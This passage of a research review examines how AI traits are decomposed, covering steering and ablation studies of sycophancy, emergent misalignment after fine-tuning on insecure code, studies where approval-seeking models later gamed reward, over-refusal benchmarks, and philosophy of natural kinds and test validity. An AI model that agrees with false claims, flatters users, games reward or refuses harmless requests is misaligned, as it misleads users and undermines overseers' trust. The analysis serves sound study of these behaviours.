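The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about .99 in the early layers and about .07 by layer 25. They became moderately more similar again from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below .2. Four other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The early layers seem to represent only that the answer matches the user's claim, while later layers also distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement.

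Different directions could still affect the same behaviour, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three models along each one. These are the changes in percentage points, averaged over layers:

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
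| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering mostly changed the intended behaviour. It was least selective for genuine agreement in Llama, which changed about 3.4 times as much as the next most affected behaviour. The largest side effect was 7.9 points, from steering praise in Llama, but praise itself changed about five times as much.

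### Does agreement divide in two?

The results are good evidence for separating praise from agreement. Sycophantic agreement was close to 0% before steering, so it had plenty of room to rise, but steering towards praise hardly increased it in the Qwen models. Steering towards sycophantic agreement didn't produce much praise either.

The evidence for two kinds of agreement is much weaker, because both rates started at or near a limit. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement only upwards and genuine agreement only downwards. Steering a single tendency to agree would look just as selective. Strengthening it would increase agreement only with false claims, because the model already accepted every true one, and weakening it would reduce agreement almost only with true claims, because the model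 already rejected nearly every false one.

A harder test avoids part of this problem. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers before steering, so the rate could move in either direction. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed the behaviour it targeted 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours, and steering along the genuine direction changed its target 2.9 times as much. Results from longer conversations were mixed. The sycophantic direction made the model give in to the user 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction, but the two had closer effects on how many times the model changed its position, with increases of 0.14 and 0.10.

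Even perfectly selective steering wouldn't show that there are two mechanisms for agreeing. Sycophantic and genuine agreement also differ in whether the answer is true. Suppose a model has one direction for agreeing and another, at right angles to it, for giving a true answer:

genuine agreement = agreeing + true

sycophantic agreement = agreeing − true

If A is the length of the "agreeing" part and T the length of the "true" part, the cosine between the two combinations is

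cosine = (A² − T²) ÷ (A² + T²)

The cosine is .99 when T is 7% of A and .07 when T is 93% of A. The two published figures would therefore appear if a model had one agreement direction throughout and gradually computed whether the answer was true.

This model would also respond selectively to steering. Adding "agreeing − true" makes it more likely to accept a false claim because both parts push that way, but for a true claim they push in opposite directions and may cancel. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty, and they don't claim to have found the only way a model represents these behaviours. One could distinguish the explanations by steering along a truth direction built from statements that no user had made and checking whether that alone turns genuine agreement into sycophantic agreement.

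The study's controlled examples are also simple and synthetic, and they cover only three behaviours. The more natural tests concern agreement, because the benchmarks they use weren't designed to measure praise. So the study doesn't show whether emotional validation, for instance, belongs with praise, with agreement or with neither.

Chen and colleagues (2025) had already steered "sycophancy" with a persona vector, a single direction for a character trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that such a vector works even if the examples used to make it mix several behaviours. If half the examples show agreement, with a direction of (1, 0), and half show praise, with a direction of (0, 1), the average direction is (0.5, 0.5), and adding it increases both. A single vector can therefore control sycophancy even if sycophancy is not a single trait.

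### Agreeing with users and believing other sources

Agreement with a user's false claims may also come from a broader, generally useful tendency to revise answers when the prompt contains new information, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four frontier models factual questions, each with a wrong answer, and varied who endorsed that answer. The models followed credible sources, such as experts and reference works, more often than they followed the user. They behaved much the same whether they were told that the user would see their answers or that only a private grader would, which is hard to explain if they agree in order to please the user.

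In a related test, half the suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, so a low sycophancy score alone can't show whether a model judges suggestions well or resists them in general.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the weights responsible for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of sycophantic answers, and they excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions. They zeroed 1,000 of the several billion weights, choosing those with the largest estimated effects. This reduced sycophancy on new questions and with new wording, and hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. But the models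 became less likely to accept corrections from credible sources. They could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so the damage did not extend to in-context learning as a whole.

When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those found for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The shared third is therefore about 40% to 50% of the overlap expected if the two behaviours depended on exactly the same weights.

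These findings and Vennemeyer's seem to conflict, but both may be right because the studies tested different behaviours. In Vennemeyer's study, steering changed sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement almost unchanged. The true claims there matched answers the models already had, so the models could agree without changing an answer. In Shapira's study, the models had to give up a wrong answer when a source corrected them. A model can be good at agreeing with true claims that match its own answers and bad at accepting corrections.

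The shared weights don't show that sycophancy and useful updating are inseparable either, because the method protected ordinary answering but not responses to credible sources. Zeroing the weights found in the sycophancy search, except those that matter for responding to credible sources, might reduce sycophancy without impairing useful updating.

Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism supports excessive praise of a user's work or excessive validation of a user's moral views. This result, from a different kind of intervention, fits Vennemeyer's separation of praise from agreement.

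### Human judgments and personality traits

Other ways of dividing sycophancy start with how people perceive chatbots. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people in three studies each read a conversation and rated the chatbot in it. The final eight questions formed three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. A single factor fitted clearly worse.

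The factors also relate differently to trust, which is a good reason to score them separately. In the last two studies, trust correlated negatively with obsequiousness (−.26 and −.34) and positively with excitement (.24 and .25), while its correlation with the total sycophancy score was near zero (−.08 and −.11).

Rehani and colleagues also report a general factor behind all three, but their design probably exaggerates it. In those two studies, some chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. Mixing the two groups makes agreement and flattery correlate, just as mixing species can make unrelated abilities correlate. In the second study, the differences between equal-sized groups alone would produce a correlation of about .50 between uncritical agreement and obsequiousness. The observed correlation was .61, which implies a correlation of only about .2 among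 chatbots with the same kind of instructions.

Using language models as judges may exaggerate even more how much sycophancy looks like a single trait. In the second study, people gave the sycophantic chatbots 3.93 out of 5 for excitement and the others 3.51. GPT-4 rated the larger collection from which those conversations came, and gave 4.92 and 2.76. Its ratings on every question may reflect one overall impression of each chatbot.

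*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) instead treats sycophancy as a combination of human personality traits, such as high extraversion with low conscientiousness. The traits come from HEXACO, a model of personality with six main traits. In small Llama and Qwen models, the paper's direction for sycophancy was most similar to its direction for extraversion. This is weak evidence that extraversion contributes to sycophancy, because the examples of both may have shared an enthusiastic style.

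*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) defines three modes of sycophancy by the motive for agreeing: warmth, approval-seeking and avoiding conflict. Gemma-2-9B played a persona for each mode in 948 situations. A classifier identified the mode perfectly from the model's activations, but with only 57.8% accuracy from the text of its replies. However, each persona had its own prompt, and activations also reflect the prompt, so the classifier may have detected differences between the prompts rather than between modes of sycophancy.

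The classifier was still 96.7% accurate without personas, when only the situation suggested the mode, but the descriptions of the situations might explain that accuracy. The three modes also shared their main direction and most of the attention heads they relied on, and removing the directions specific to a mode changed the model's output by less than 7%. The study shows that a model can represent different reasons for agreeing, but gives little evidence that those reasons produce separate kinds of sycophancy.

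Most of these decompositions separate agreement with a user's views from flattery. Vennemeyer's steering and Rehani's ratings are fairly independent evidence for this, since the steering concerns the inside of a model and the ratings concern how people perceive it. Ye's taxonomy makes a similar distinction but adds less, because it summarises earlier research and Vennemeyer co-wrote it. The decompositions differ in how they divide sycophancy further. Excitement is a separate factor in Rehani's ratings, while Jain and colleagues treat liveliness as part of the approval-seeking mode.

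### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Misalignment seems to behave quite differently. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models (trained them further) on a small dataset of examples in which an assistant writes code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful responses to general prompts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

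In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code isn't enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational did not have it either, so the vulnerabilities alone aren't enough. The effect seems to depend on the assistant doing something harmful without a legitimate reason.

Training a model to write insecure code can also make its conversation toxic, which is evidence that the two behaviors share a cause. If they depended on unrelated tendencies, training a model to produce one would be unlikely to produce the other. One possible cause is a persona. A language model has learned to write like many kinds of people, and examples of unexplained sabotage might make it write more like a malicious person in general. Educational examples would not have this effect, because a well-meaning teacher also writes insecure code to show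 students what to avoid.

Researchers have since looked inside models for persona features, patterns of activation associated with a type of character. If the persona explanation is right, increasing such a feature in an ordinary model should cause misbehaviour on many topics, and suppressing it in a fine-tuned model should reduce misbehaviour on topics that were not in the training data. Finding only that the feature is more active after fine-tuning would be weaker evidence, because the increase might be a by-product.

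The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". Developers train models to avoid many kinds of harmful behaviour, and weakening the effects of that training could bring them all back at once. The behaviours would then return together because they shared a restraint, even if they had different causes. The educational control counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which any training on insecure code weakens the restraint. A more direct test would compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before its safety training. If fine-tuning only removes a restraint, the two should misbehave in similar ways.

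The effect is also uneven. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the educational control shows that it depends heavily on the context of the training examples. An average rate of misbehaviour can hide further differences. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its answers to ten questions. This would look like a broad trait if the model misbehaved 10% of the time on every question, but not if it misbehaved every time on one question and never on the others.

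To help test whether misalignment is a single trait, researchers could fine-tune a few hundred copies of a model on different samples of insecure code and score each copy on several kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, hostility and dangerous advice. If these kinds of misbehaviour come from one cause, copies that are more deceptive than average should also be more hostile. If the scores are reliable but uncorrelated, fine-tuning probably increases several tendencies separately.

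### How the choice of intervention affects the answer

The researchers intervened on sycophancy and misalignment in different ways, and the methods favour different answers, so the results don't by themselves show that sycophancy is several traits and misalignment is one. A difference-in-means direction comes from examples chosen to differ in one behaviour, so it emphasises whatever makes that behaviour distinctive. Fine-tuning can change any weight that helps the model reproduce the training examples, and nothing in the process stops other behaviour from changing too unless the developer adds examples of it.

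Sycophancy also looks more like a single trait when researchers change it through training. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which models that had learned to seek approval in simple interactions later used more strategic ways to get reward. They cite another study in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. At least part of the contrast between sycophancy and misalignment therefore comes from the difference between steering and training.

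A fairer comparison would apply both methods to both traits. Researchers could fine-tune a model to flatter users, using only examples in which its factual answers are correct, and then measure how often it agrees with false claims. They could also build separate directions for insecure code and hostile replies, and test whether steering along one changes the other behavior. For both traits, fine-tuning on one behavior might change the related ones too, while steering might change each behavior separately. In that case, developers deciding what to check after fine-tuning would have good reason to use the broad traits, while those designing steering vectors would need the narrower ones.

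## Whether a difference in mechanism is a difference in capability

Researchers who ablate, steer or scan a system find out which parts produce a performance. Many also want to use those parts to distinguish one capability from another, but philosophers disagree about whether mechanisms can be used this way.

Two systems add whole numbers. The first works column by column and carries, as children learn to do at school. The second looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Both score 100% on a test that stays within this range.

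### The argument from natural kinds

The case for saying that these systems have different capabilities goes roughly like this:

1. A good category supports generalisation, so what researchers learn about some of its members holds for the others.
2. Such generalisations hold because the members share a mechanism that keeps their properties together.
3. Members with different mechanisms will therefore behave differently in some new situation.
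4. So researchers should split a category if its members work by different mechanisms, and merge two categories if they share one.

The two adders illustrate this argument. Someone who has seen the first system add two-digit numbers can expect it to add three-digit numbers, but the second system's table has no entries for them. Damage also affects the systems differently. If the first stops carrying from the units to the tens, it fails on the 45% of sums in which the units add up to 10 or more, and its answers to those are always 10 too low. If the second loses a random 45% of its table entries, the sums it gets wrong have nothing in common. Both systems then score 55%, but only someone who knows the mechanisms can predict which sums the first will get wrong.

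The theory behind the argument comes mainly from the philosopher Richard Boyd. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is organised, and Boyd held that it is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. For example, de Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that a disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment go together because the same bodily process produces them. Bacterial and viral pneumonia can both cause fever and a cough, but antibiotics work only against the bacterial kind, so doctors have good reason to separate them. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) quote a remark that the theory is as close to a consensus as philosophers ever get.

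Neuroscientists often assume something similar. In what *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Burnston, 2022) calls the standard framework, memory and attention are natural kinds that explain behaviour and exist in brain activity. Some philosophers have drawn drastic conclusions from this way of thinking. Paul Griffiths argued that the states people call emotions are too unlike one another to form a natural kind, and that psychologists should drop the term. Edouard Machery made the same argument about the term "concept".

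Boyd's own rule was milder. According to *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022), he wanted scientists to split a category when its members differed in what they do, or how they do it, in a way that mattered for inference. By this rule, a difference in mechanism justifies a split only if it changes some prediction.

### Different mechanisms for the same job

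Different mechanisms can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisation. In an example that Francken and colleagues borrow from Daniel Dennett, lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron but become magnetic in different ways. Someone who wants to pick up nails can treat them as one kind, but someone who needs a magnet that switches off has to distinguish electromagnets from the other two.

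Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany, gave correct answers to arithmetic problems by watching for unconscious movements of the questioner's head. Hardly anyone would say that he could add, which seems to support the view that a difference in mechanism is a difference in capability. But investigators discovered his method by studying his behaviour. A test in which the questioner didn't know the answer would have been enough to distinguish Hans from a child who can add, so nobody needed to examine his brain. Francken and colleagues reply that a difference in behaviour isn't always a reason to distinguish two capacities either, since people behave differently on two tests that may still require the same capacity. In their view, the case for putting Hans in a separate category rests on both his behaviour and what we know about horses.

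The question is harder when no difference in behaviour remains. Suppose the second adder's table covered every sum that anyone will ever ask for. A defender of the argument from mechanisms could still point out that the two systems would fail differently if damaged. A functionalist, who defines a capability by what it achieves, could answer that resistance to damage is another property and should have its own score. The functionalist seems right. A difference in mechanism is a good reason to look for a difference in what two systems can do, but it does not establish one. Burnell and colleagues took a similar view when they defined DeepMind's ten faculties by what a system accomplishes.

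A general rule of merging categories that share a mechanism is just as doubtful. Computer processors usually add and subtract with the same circuit, so a fault in it can ruin both. An engineer who repairs processors can treat adding and subtracting as one capability, but a teacher can't, because children may learn to add long before they learn to subtract.

*Representational pluralism*, a post on a philosophy blog, applies the functionalist reply to human thought. On this view, people may think with several kinds of representation, but these belong to a single psychological category because they play a common role in higher cognition. If so, Machery's evidence that concepts are a mixed group would not be a reason to drop the term "concept".

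Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, rejects the second premise. He argues that a good category needs a stable cluster of properties, whatever makes it stable, and that a shared mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient. This view would let us keep many useful categories, but stability in familiar cases is weak evidence of stability in unfamiliar ones. For example, someone who knew how language models repeat digits could have predicted, without testing any model, that a good digit span might not mean the same in a model as it does in people.

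### Which differences count

Even someone who accepts all four steps has to decide when two mechanisms are different. Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that this decision always depends partly on convention. People have to choose which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Craver therefore doubts that mechanisms are objective enough to settle disputes about categories.

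Whether two systems have different mechanisms can depend on the level of detail at which we describe them. Suppose one system adds numbers column by column and another looks up each sum in a table. To add 47 and 38, the first system needs the sum of 7 and 8, which it may get from a table of the 100 one-digit sums, so in fine detail it also works by lookup. In broad outline, both systems turn two numbers into their sum. We can describe one as an algorithm and the other as a table only at an intermediate level of detail.

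Francken, Craver and colleagues describe a similar case in vision. People use expectations to make sense of noisy images. Higher visual areas might do this by suppressing predicted signals, so that only surprising ones get through, or by strengthening predicted signals until they outweigh the alternatives. These count as one mechanism when described in outline, but as two when described in more detail. If every detail counted, no two people would share a mechanism, because no two brains are identical cell for cell.

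AI researchers face this choice when they use sparse autoencoders, the method behind Sun and colleagues' parcels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of features researchers find depends on the settings they choose, and that they have no principled way to decide between the results. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single true decomposition, though many researchers treat the problem as an obstacle to finding the true features. The level of detail can also change a study's conclusion. For instance, the more neurons Han and colleagues counted, the less separate their domains looked.

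Deciding where a mechanism ends is no easier. An electromagnet doesn't attract iron without electricity, but it isn't obvious that the power supply is part of the magnet. If the second adder kept its table in a separate file, one could likewise ask whether the file was part of the system. Hendrycks's group and DeepMind's answered this kind of question differently when they decided whether AI systems could use web search during a test.

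A defender of Boyd's theory can reply that a kind may have more than one mechanism, and that researchers should include every mechanism that holds the cluster together. But then researchers have to know the cluster before they can identify the mechanisms, and they were supposed to use the mechanisms to decide which clusters to recognise.

Another reply is to accept that interests play a part. Francken and colleagues think there are several legitimate ways to divide up capacities, as long as each fits the causes at work. The boundaries still aren't arbitrary, because a researcher's interests settle which predictions matter, but which level of detail best makes those predictions is a factual question. Someone who needs three-digit sums has to distinguish a system that does column addition from one that uses a table of two-digit sums, but can ignore how the first system gets 7 + 8. This reply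 is convincing, but it weakens the original argument. Two researchers who want different predictions may count different numbers of capabilities, and further study of the mechanisms won't show that either is wrong.

### Finding mechanisms with the old labels

Another objection concerns how researchers find mechanisms. Francken and colleagues discuss two tests of response inhibition. In the stop-signal task, a person has to press a key unless a stop signal is given. In the Simon task, a person sometimes has to press a left-hand button in response to something on the right. A researcher might check whether both tasks engage the same brain mechanism to learn whether they measure the same capacity.

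Neuroscientists identify the mechanism of inhibition by comparing brain activity during a task with activity during rest or a control task, or by comparing patients who fail the task with people who pass it. Which parts of the brain seem relevant therefore depends on the tasks, which researchers choose because psychologists already regard them as tests of inhibition. Studies of circuits in language models also begin with pairs of inputs for a task that has a familiar name, such as verb agreement. This method is unlikely to find a capability in a model that nobody has thought to name.

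Francken and colleagues argue that the circle isn't vicious, because researchers can use different tasks each time they go round it. Earlier experiments had suggested both mechanisms for using expectations in vision. Kok and colleagues (2012) then designed a new experiment in which sounds cued people to expect particular patterns, and the results favoured the mechanism that strengthens expected signals. The study of temperature developed similarly. Scientists started from the feeling of heat and improved their instruments and their concept of temperature together, without a secure foundation for either.

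Repeating the process helps only if the results can contradict the labels. They did in H.M.'s case, when tests of his "memory" showed that he could still learn a skill. If researchers accept only new tasks that fit the existing category, they can repeat the process indefinitely without correcting the category. Francken and colleagues also concede that a field might settle on categories that small changes can't improve, even though a very different scheme would be better.

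*How to build a cognitive ontology* (Francken, 2025) proposes starting with tasks and looking for the best way to organise the behaviour. One reason is that a brain mechanism can contribute to many capacities, and a capacity can depend on many mechanisms, so a list of capacities can't simply be derived from a list of mechanisms, or the reverse. Francken expects this approach to produce narrower concepts that depend more on context.

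### Categories from brain data

Other researchers have tried to escape the circle by using imaging data to suggest the categories. *Discovering Relations Between Mind, Brain, and Mental Disorders Using Topic Mapping* found groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles and related these groups to brain activity. The paper also describes earlier work by Smith and colleagues, who analysed a database of imaging experiments and found networks very similar to those seen in people at rest. People at rest aren't given a task, so these networks probably don't depend much on the experimenters' labels. But Smith and colleagues worked out what each network does from the database's descriptions of the experiments, which contain the old categories.

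In a much larger attempt, Beam and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to analyse the text and brain-scan results of more than 18,000 papers, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. An early version of their framework had six domains, each of which linked a circuit of brain structures to a set of mental functions. They compared the results with the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a set of dimensions for research on mental illness, and with the DSM, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis.

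The new domains' links between brain structures and mental functions did hold up better than those of the established domains in papers that Beam and colleagues had left out of the analysis. This makes it unlikely that the new domains merely fitted accidents of the first set of papers. Quah, Jo and colleagues, in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, also cite recent evidence that RDoC is too broad or not specific enough for the brain circuits it is meant to describe.

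The comparison was a little unfair, though, because Beam and colleagues built their domains from imaging papers and the DSM has a different purpose. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* describes the DSM's diagnoses as implicitly "practical kinds", classes that are useful whether or not their members share a cause. The papers left out of the analysis also came from the same literature as the rest and used much the same tasks and vocabulary. If neuroscientists habitually write "memory" when they see activity in the hippocampus, the link will hold up in new papers even if some of their interpretations of that activity are wrong.

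Beam and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that their domains describe imaging research better than the old headings do. It doesn't show whether the domains are also better categories for scoring people. To find out, researchers could test a few hundred people on several tasks from each new domain and check whether those tasks correlate with one another more strongly than tasks grouped under the old headings do.

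### Four accounts of validity

Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about what makes a test valid, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about the two adders. None of them discusses this example, so the conclusions here come from applying their definitions.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, give mechanisms the largest role. For them, a test is valid if the attribute it is supposed to measure exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. If the attribute is skill at column addition, a test of two-digit sums can measure it in the first system but not in the second, whose score depends on how many sums it has stored. Redefining the attribute as getting two-digit sums right wouldn't make the test valid, because the attribute would then be the performance itself and couldn't cause it. The account requires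 a real cause but doesn't specify how finely to describe it.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks Borsboom's standard is too demanding for language models. Researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, and not for anything as broad as reasoning. Han and colleagues' experiments cover broader domains but still fall short of the standard, because they show that a model depends on certain neurons, not that differences in those neurons explain why one model scores higher than another.

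Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws, in which a construct is defined by its relations to other constructs. In such a network, someone who can add two-digit numbers should usually be able to add longer ones and solve simple word problems. The second system breaks this pattern because it scores perfectly on two-digit sums and zero on three-digit ones. When scores conflict with the network, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. That suspicion would be correct in this case, because the table already contains the answer to every question on the test. But a system with a much larger table would count as able to add if it showed all the expected relations, because on this account mechanism matters only if it affects other scores.

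Borsboom and colleagues object that psychologists can rarely identify a construct unambiguously by its relations to other constructs. Freiesleben replies that researchers can give a language model many more tests than a person would sit through. More tests help only if the theory predicts what they should show. In Freiesleben's deliberately simple illustration, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Mathematical knowledge might fit that pattern just as well. AI benchmark scores also share a strong general factor, so a reasoning test, however good, would probably correlate with tests of emotional intelligence.

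On a third account, which Michael Kane developed, validity belongs to what people infer from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to AI in four steps:

1. State the intended inference.
2. List the conditions under which it would be valid.
3. Collect evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Suppose each adder gets 200 randomly chosen two-digit sums right. One can then be 95% confident that it gets at least 98.5% of all two-digit sums right, and this inference is valid for both adders. To infer that an adder could do a shop's accounts, one must also assume that its accuracy carries over to longer numbers, which is true only of the first adder. Knowing the mechanism would help show whether accuracy carries over, but so would testing a few longer sums, which is much easier.

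Freiesleben criticizes this account for giving little help in saying what a test measures. In their joint paper, Freiesleben and Zezulka treat Kane's and Borsboom's accounts as complementary, since Kane's concerns what we may conclude from a score and Borsboom's concerns what exists. That seems sensible, because a shopkeeper needs only the right conclusion about the shop's accounts, while a researcher who wants to explain why the second system fails needs to know about the table.

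Pluralists would say that whether the adders share a capability depends on why someone is asking. They do for a user who needs only two-digit sums, but not for an engineer who has to extend or repair them. Sullivan (2017), in *Coordinated pluralism as a means to facilitate integrative taxonomies of cognition*, wants researchers to coordinate their categories by combining the best parts of several existing projects. Without coordination, one laboratory could test "addition" with two-digit sums and another with three-digit sums, and they would report scores of 100% and 0% for the same system.

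## When to split, merge, redefine or drop a dimension

When two laboratories mean different things by "addition", someone has to decide whether to keep it as one dimension, split it in two or give it a narrower name. Researchers faced decisions like this in all nine cases, mostly without agreed rules.

| Case | Original decomposition | Evidence against it | Rival explanation | Revision made or resisted |
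|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One faculty | H.M. and K.F. lost different kinds of memory | Damage to two places in one system | Split into short-term and long-term memory |
| General intelligence | One ability behind all tests | Schooling seems to improve some tests directly; animals' scores correlate weakly | Unreliable tests; people choose how long to study | Kept as a summary of scores, cause undecided |
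| Executive functions | Inhibition, shifting, updating | Inhibition tasks share nothing that the other tasks lack | Noisy tasks | Inhibition merged into a common factor in adults; open in animals |
| Evolutionary categories | Perception, cognition, action | Single brain regions show activity of all three kinds | One region can serve several abilities | Cisek's replacement still untested |
| Human lists applied to AI | Ten abilities; five personality traits | Models' answers don't form the five human traits | Habit of agreeing with every statement | Comparison of personality with people doubtful; ability lists unchanged |
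| AI benchmark scores | A separate ability for each kind of benchmark | One factor explains most of the variance | Model size and shared ancestry | Overall index for rough ranking, separate scores kept |
| Language and reasoning in models | Formal and functional competence | Neurons fall into four domains, three of them kinds of reasoning | Wording and format of the questions | Split of reasoning proposed, weakest for social reasoning |
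| In-context learning | One ability | Ablation separates copying from few-shot accuracy | Researchers selected the heads by different measures | Good case for splitting off copying |
| Sycophancy and misalignment | One trait each | Steering separates praise from agreement | Steering favours narrow traits, fine-tuning broad ones | Good case for splitting off praise; misalignment kept |

The most secure revisions, such as splitting off copying or praise, rest on two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Where researchers had little besides correlations, as with the general factor in AI scores, rival explanations remain possible.

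### Criteria for five decisions

The literature supplies most of the criteria for revising a dimension. An asterisk marks those that come from the cases instead.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Tests agree within each part but not between the parts, and separate scores predict new data better than one score | Reliability; whether interventions were selective in both directions; whether each behaviour had room to rise and fall* |
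| Merge | Tests of the two dimensions correlate as highly as their reliabilities allow, and no intervention changes one without the other* | Shared format; a wide mix of ages or model sizes; relatives counted as independent cases |
| Redefine | Tests agree with one another, but relate to other measures in ways the name doesn't predict | A second format; whether general ability explains the relations |
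| Restrict to a population | The test relates to its construct differently in different populations or settings | Whether test-takers with equal totals tend to get the same items right |
| Drop | No group of its tests agrees, and its score predicts nothing that other scores miss* | Reliability; sample size; ceiling effects; whether anyone expects the parts to correlate |

Cronbach and Meehl's rule that a split needs new data also applies to the other decisions, because a revision based on one sample may fit only that sample.

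Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran several of these checks on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them with a simple formula:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

In one version, each model had a single ability for both benchmarks, and in the other it had a separate ability for each. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. These are the average gains from using separate abilities:

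| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Two on reasoning | .016 |
| Two on knowledge | .002 |
| One on reasoning, one on knowledge | .011 |
| Two on refusal | .021 |
| Two on over-refusal | .010 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | .062 |

Treating two benchmarks as measures of separate abilities helps no more when one tests reasoning and the other knowledge than when both test reasoning, which is an argument for merging reasoning and knowledge. But the open models in the sample ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. They suggest subtracting the first principal component from the scores and repeating the analysis. It would also help to fine-tune a model on new facts. If this raised its knowledge score without changing its reasoning score, that would be a good reason to keep both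 dimensions.

Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. This pattern doesn't establish that refusal and over-refusal should be split, because a single tendency to refuse would also produce it. The one-ability formula can't represent such a tendency, because in that formula, more ability means higher scores on both benchmarks. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some other benchmarks for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for over-refusal, so the gain of .062 may show only that the two scores run in opposite directions. Reporting both scores is still useful in practice, because a model that got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones would improve on both, and a single measure of how often it refuses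 could miss that.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, illustrates redefinition. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). General ability could also explain some of this difference. The same test did not reclassify every benchmark, since OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, correlated much more strongly with its own group than with any capability. It therefore seems wrong to call BBQ accuracy a measure of bias alone. This matters because developers often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model.

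Before splitting, merging, redefining or dropping a dimension, researchers should check whether benchmarks correlate because they share a format. Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they share a format and whether they share a concept. The coefficients were .275 for format and .138 for concept. When the only format distinction was whether an AI model grades the benchmark, the coefficients were .526 and −.058. Two benchmarks may therefore correlate mainly because an AI model graded both.

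Restricting a dimension is usually the easiest revision, because it changes only the conclusions and not the scores. It is the last of the four steps that Freiesleben and Zezulka take from Kane. Researchers can also restrict a dimension to particular settings. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. The topics may also have differed, but a score from single questions clearly shouldn't be used to describe behavior in long arguments.

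Dropping a dimension needs the most caution. If nearly every model gets full marks, the test is no longer useful, but the construct may be fine. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks because the best model was hardly ahead of the median one, but that doesn't mean the abilities behind them don't exist. Weak correlations among a score's components are also no reason to drop it if it isn't meant to measure one thing. The Apgar score, which Desai and colleagues mention, adds up five signs of a newborn's condition, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate.

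### A sycophancy score taken apart

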